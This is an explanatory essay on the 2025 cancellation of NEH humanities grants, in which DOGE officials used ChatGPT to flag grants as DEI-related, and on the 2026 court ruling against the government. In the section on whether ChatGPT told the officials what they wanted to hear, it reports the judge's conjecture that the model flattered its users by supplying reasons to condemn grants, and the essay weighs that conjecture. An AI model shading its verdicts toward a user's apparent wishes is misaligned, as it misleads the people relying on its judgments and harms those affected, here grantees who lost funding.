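In early April 2025, the US government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded. The NEH is a federal agency that funds research, archives and documentaries in fields such as history and literature. Two officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and in May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, has published 39 exhibits from the case, including the prompt, many of ChatGPT's answers and sworn testimony from the officials.

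The officials looked for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad label for efforts to include people of different races, sexes and backgrounds. They used ChatGPT as one would use a judge model to apply a policy on harm, though they didn't ask whether any project did harm. The stakes were higher than for a new application, because several grantees had already taken leave from their jobs to do the work.

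### From staff ratings to canceled grants

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end DEI programs and grants as far as the law allowed, and to identify grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" such programs. NEH staff then went through the grants awarded since January 2021. Wolfson (2025) explains in *historical review of grants*, an e-mail to the two officials, that program directors rated their own offices' grants under three headings: DEI, gender ideology and environmental justice. Each grant got a rating of high, medium, low or "not applicable" (N/A).

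The two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office the president had created to cut spending. They first met the agency's leaders on March 12, 2025. Neither had worked in government, grant-making or the humanities. They accepted the staff's DEI flags, and Fox ran the N/A grants through ChatGPT to look for more.

ChatGPT received a short description of each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Its answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", include an explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox gave the model no definition of "DEI", and in *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026) he said he didn't know how it understood the term.

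Fox merged the grants that got a "yes" with those that staff had flagged. He and Cavanaugh then turned to the grants from President Biden's term that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI. They presumed these were wasteful unless the grants fitted the new administration's priorities. The few grants that were kept were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The counts in the table come from McMahon's opinion and from ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

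| Grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Merged "DEI" list, from ChatGPT and staff together | 1,057 |
| Biden-era grants that neither had flagged | about 400 |
| Listed for cancellation | about 1,477 |
| Spared | about 40 |

### ChatGPT's rate of "yes"

The plaintiffs' brief states that 97% of the active grants were gone by April 3. This is the share of grants that the government canceled (1,477 of about 1,517). The officials canceled grants well beyond those linked to DEI, so the figure doesn't show what share of the descriptions ChatGPT linked to DEI. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 (91%) doesn't give that share either, because the merged list includes grants that staff had flagged and ChatGPT never judged.

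The other counts allow a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT answered "yes". If all of the roughly 400 unflagged grants went through ChatGPT, it answered "no" to about 400 of the 1,162 descriptions and "yes" to the other 66%. Subtracting the merged list from the total of 1,517 instead leaves 460 unflagged grants, which lowers the share to 60%. Both figures assume that Fox submitted no expired grants. That may be false, because in his e-mail of March 19, *NEH Grants* (Fox, 2025), he attached one list of all the N/A grants he had flagged and another of only the active ones. The plaintiffs filed the spreadsheet of answers as Exhibit 11, and the true rate can be counted from it.

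Even a rate of 60% is high, because the agency's staff had rated all these grants "not applicable". If the staff were right, ChatGPT's specificity was around 40% or lower. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, a judge model with that specificity would refuse about 600 of the 980 acceptable ones.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because staff and ChatGPT answered different questions. According to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, staff had rated how far a grant *promoted* DEI, which is a narrower test than whether it relates to DEI at all. The record also can't show how many DEI grants ChatGPT would have missed, because Fox didn't submit the ones that staff had already flagged. The record therefore can't provide the full comparison between a judge model and human reviewers that the research literature lacks.

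### Four verdicts

ChatGPT answered "yes" for all four of these projects. The Colfax verdict appears in the plaintiffs' brief and the other three in McMahon's opinion.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason | Does the project relate "at all" to DEI? |
|---|---|---|
| A documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black people in Louisiana | The event affected Black civil rights | Yes |
| Recovery of damaged ancient manuscripts of texts attributed to Moses | The texts offer insight into Jewish thought | Arguably |
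| Digital display of old medical books with flaps that readers lift | It fills a gap in digitization and so promotes "inclusivity" | No |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials | No |

The plaintiffs and the judge picked these examples to make a point, so they can't show how common such answers were. They are still useful for finding out what went wrong, because the causes differ.

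The Colfax verdict was correct for the question asked, but the question was too broad. A film about racial violence does relate to DEI in some way, but it doesn't "provide or advance" a DEI program, which is what the president's order told agencies to look for. Because the question included the words "at all", it tested a grant's subject instead of what the grant does. A more capable model would have made the same mistake, and might have made it more consistently.

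The same wording would not work in a policy on harm, because a model asked whether a project relates at all to harm should answer "yes" for a cancer trial, a study of road accidents and a history of the First World War. The longer version of the "harm life" policy avoids this problem by having the model judge whether the funded work itself does the harm.

The officials also lacked a workable definition of DEI. Fox testified that they had applied the definitions in the president's orders, but the plaintiffs point out that the orders don't define DEI. Fox answered "It's subjective" when asked whether a project that promotes a minority group conflicted with the orders.

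The wording of the question and the project description both contributed to ChatGPT's answer about the manuscripts. The project was highly technical. Scholars would photograph faded pages at many wavelengths of light to make the writing legible. The description also mentioned that the texts would provide insight into Jewish thought, and ChatGPT's one-sentence reason rests on that phrase. Because the question included the words "at all", one phrase was enough. A question about the project's main purpose would probably have produced a different answer from the same description.

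The plastics verdict was mostly the model's error. The description alone makes it clear that the project was about industrial lobbying and waste. ChatGPT's explanation summarizes it fairly well and mentions nothing to do with diversity, but ends with "#DEI". At 178 characters, the answer also exceeds the prompt's limit of 120, and it uses the phrase "this description", which the prompt had banned.

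The format probably made such answers more likely. ChatGPT wrote "Yes." before its explanation, so the explanation could justify that verdict but not change it. The prompt also didn't offer "unclear" as an answer. Asking for the explanation first might have changed some verdicts, as it did in the experiment on moral judgments.

Fox's testimony doesn't identify the model either. He said he ran an OpenAI model inside Excel, which he first described as something other than ChatGPT but later agreed was ChatGPT. Without the version and settings, nobody can rerun the test exactly or measure how often the verdicts would have changed by chance. A strong model from late 2026 would very likely get the plastics history right, but the Colfax film would still lose its grant.

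### The missing applications

Fox and Cavanaugh worked from grant descriptions a few sentences long. Cavanaugh testified that they hadn't opened the grant applications or looked at project websites. This reduced their work, but it meant the model judged grants by descriptions that the applicant or the agency had written for another purpose.

One description concerned a building project in Alaska that would house humanities programs together and display the archives of a center for Native languages. It promised better access to "diverse humanities collections". The reason in the spreadsheet was that the project promoted "inclusion and diverse perspectives", a phrase that isn't in the description. Fox defended that verdict in the deposition and said that ChatGPT might have written parts of the reason.

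Applicants had good reason to use words like "diverse". The law that created the NEH directs it to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. A search for anything related to diversity was therefore bound to find projects that did what Congress had asked for. A funder can have the same problem when it adds an exclusion rule to an existing program, because applicants wrote their proposals to fit the earlier criteria.

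Fox first used a cruder method, searching grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot" before the first meeting with the agency. The list didn't include "white" or "heterosexual". Fox testified that he discarded the list after that meeting, though McMahon counts keyword searches among the methods used to select grants.

The list of search words was plainly one-sided. ChatGPT may have applied the term "DEI" in an equally one-sided way, but that would be much harder to check. None of the search words that McMahon quotes appears in the quoted description of the plastics project, so the cruder word search might have avoided ChatGPT's mistake there.

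### What people did with the answers

Fox defended the process by saying that people made the decisions. In *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox*, he said that he had read every description and edited every reason, and that ChatGPT was "not the decision-making factor". He said its answers only helped him explain his thinking to the agency's leaders. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked why he had needed a model for that, he said he didn't know.

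It was possible to read all 1,162 descriptions, which would take about 39 hours at two minutes each. Wolfson sent the staff's ratings on March 13, and Fox e-mailed the newly flagged grants six days later. But the claim to have edited every reason conflicts with the spreadsheets. ACLS found that the reasons for the Colfax film and for an anthology of Jewish writers were identical in ChatGPT's output and in the merged list. The plastics verdict is also hard to explain if somebody checked it carefully.

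The agency's leaders were supposed to provide a further check, but they weren't told about ChatGPT when Fox wrote to them on March 19 that "we flagged for DEI involvement upon review". McDonald testified that he didn't know a model had written the reasons, and that he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for the job. A reviewer who thinks a colleague has studied each grant will look for different errors than one who knows that a model produced a twenty-word answer.

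McDonald still objected, and on April 1 he recommended sparing every grant whose stated reason showed no real link to DEI. But he wrote in the same e-mail that it was "your decision", meaning DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, yet in the deposition Fox repeatedly said that the final decision belonged to McDonald and Wolfson. People were involved at every stage, but each side could say that the other had decided. A funder that keeps "a human in the loop" should write down which human has the power to overrule the model.

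ChatGPT probably had less influence on the outcome than the publicity suggests. Officials spared only about 40 of the roughly 400 grants that nobody had flagged, so a grant with a "no" had about one chance in ten of surviving. A grant with a "yes" had none, because Cavanaugh didn't allow any grant linked to DEI on the list of grants to keep. If the 700 or so grants with a "yes" would otherwise have survived at the same rate, about 70 of them lost their funding because of ChatGPT's verdicts. The rest would have lost it anyway, and ChatGPT only supplied a reason.

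### Did ChatGPT tell the officials what they wanted to hear?

McMahon suggests another explanation for the strange answers. ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is conjecture, and the judge writes only that it would "hardly be surprising".

Chatbots tend to agree with what a user seems to want. A second version of the prompt, on another sheet of Fox's workbook, includes the phrase "from the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants", which is close to telling the model which answer would be welcome. However, the plaintiffs' count of 1,162 descriptions refers to the version with the plainer wording.

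The part about repeated requests is weaker. Each row of the spreadsheet contains the whole prompt followed by one description, which suggests that the software sent every grant as a separate request. If so, the model could not have inferred anything from earlier requests. ChatGPT also seems to have answered "no" hundreds of times. A very broad question and careless answers would explain most of the known verdicts without any tendency to please the user.

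Someone could test the conjecture by resubmitting the descriptions as a person looking for grants to *keep*. If many answers changed to "no", the model was following the user's apparent wishes. The result would apply only to the model tested, which may not be the one Fox used. A funder can run the same test on its own judge model, and should in any case avoid prompts that reveal what it hopes to find.

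### The government's arguments and the ruling

The government argued that the review and cancellations were lawful steps to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It said that McDonald, the agency's head, had made the final decision. It also argued that the grants were contracts and that the case was therefore in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims.

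Judge McMahon rejected the government's argument that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to the officials' powers, not on the terms of their grants. They also wanted the cancellations undone rather than a payment. The Court of Federal Claims can't hear these constitutional claims, so the plaintiffs would have had nowhere to bring them.

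On the merits, the judge held that the mass cancellation was unlawful for three reasons:

- It violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In an earlier order, McMahon had found it likely that the government chose grants for the viewpoints they expressed and for their association with the previous administration.
- It violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment. The plaintiffs had pointed to grants canceled for reasons such as being about a "Black lawyer" or "Jewish writers".
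- It was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers. Congress gave the power to award grants to the NEH's chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council, and no law gave DOGE any authority to select or cancel them.

ChatGPT's answers mattered most directly to the equal protection claim, because many of them name a race or religion as the reason. The plaintiffs' lawyer asked Fox whether he had done anything to keep the model from discriminating. On race he said no, and on sex he replied that it "didn't matter", since the model's answers were only an intermediate step. But the claim didn't depend on ChatGPT alone. *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026), a list that the plaintiffs filed, includes at least one grant whose only stated reason is that the NEH had identified DEI involvement.

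The opinion doesn't settle whether it is irrational, in the legal sense, to cancel a grant on the basis of a twenty-word answer from a chatbot, which might be the question other funding agencies would most like answered. The plaintiffs had also argued that canceling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasons for what they do. McMahon didn't decide that claim, because the plaintiffs had won on other grounds and the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear it.

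The ruling is probably most vulnerable on whether the case was in the right court. In a 2025 emergency order about health research grants, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote and concluded that the district court in that case probably lacked jurisdiction over the cancellations themselves. McMahon distinguishes that case because it arose under the Administrative Procedure Act. A higher court could disagree about jurisdiction without endorsing how Fox and Cavanaugh chose the grants. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because it comes from a single district court.

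### Who answers for a model's verdict

The defendants were the agencies and their officials, and all three holdings concern what those officials did. Fox chose the question and the descriptions, put the answers into the lists and sent the cancellation notices. A model has no legal power to end a grant, so its "yes" could have an effect only if someone who controlled the money acted on it.

The officials are responsible whether they used ChatGPT only as a tool in making their own decisions, as Fox argued, or copied its answers without thinking. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so the judgment is against the government and doesn't require either man to pay damages.

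The ruling applies less directly to private funders because the First Amendment restricts the government. A private foundation can generally decline to support a book because it dislikes the argument, though it must still honor its contracts and obey other laws against discrimination. For a public funder, a rule about what a project physically does, such as flooding a valley, should be much easier to defend than a rule about the subject of a film. But a loosely worded harm policy could end up being applied to opinions instead of acts if a model treated a history of chemical weapons as a chemical weapons project.

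The grantees couldn't have learned any of this from their letters. One version stated that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and cited the president's agenda, but gave no reason specific to the project. The letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had drafted them, typed in the signature and sent them from an account outside the agency's official e-mail system.

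The government's first disclosure to the court didn't reveal the use of ChatGPT either. None of its 27 documents showed how anyone had selected the grants. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompt. The plastics history's author learned the case against the project, including the hashtag at the end of it, only through the lawsuit and that order.
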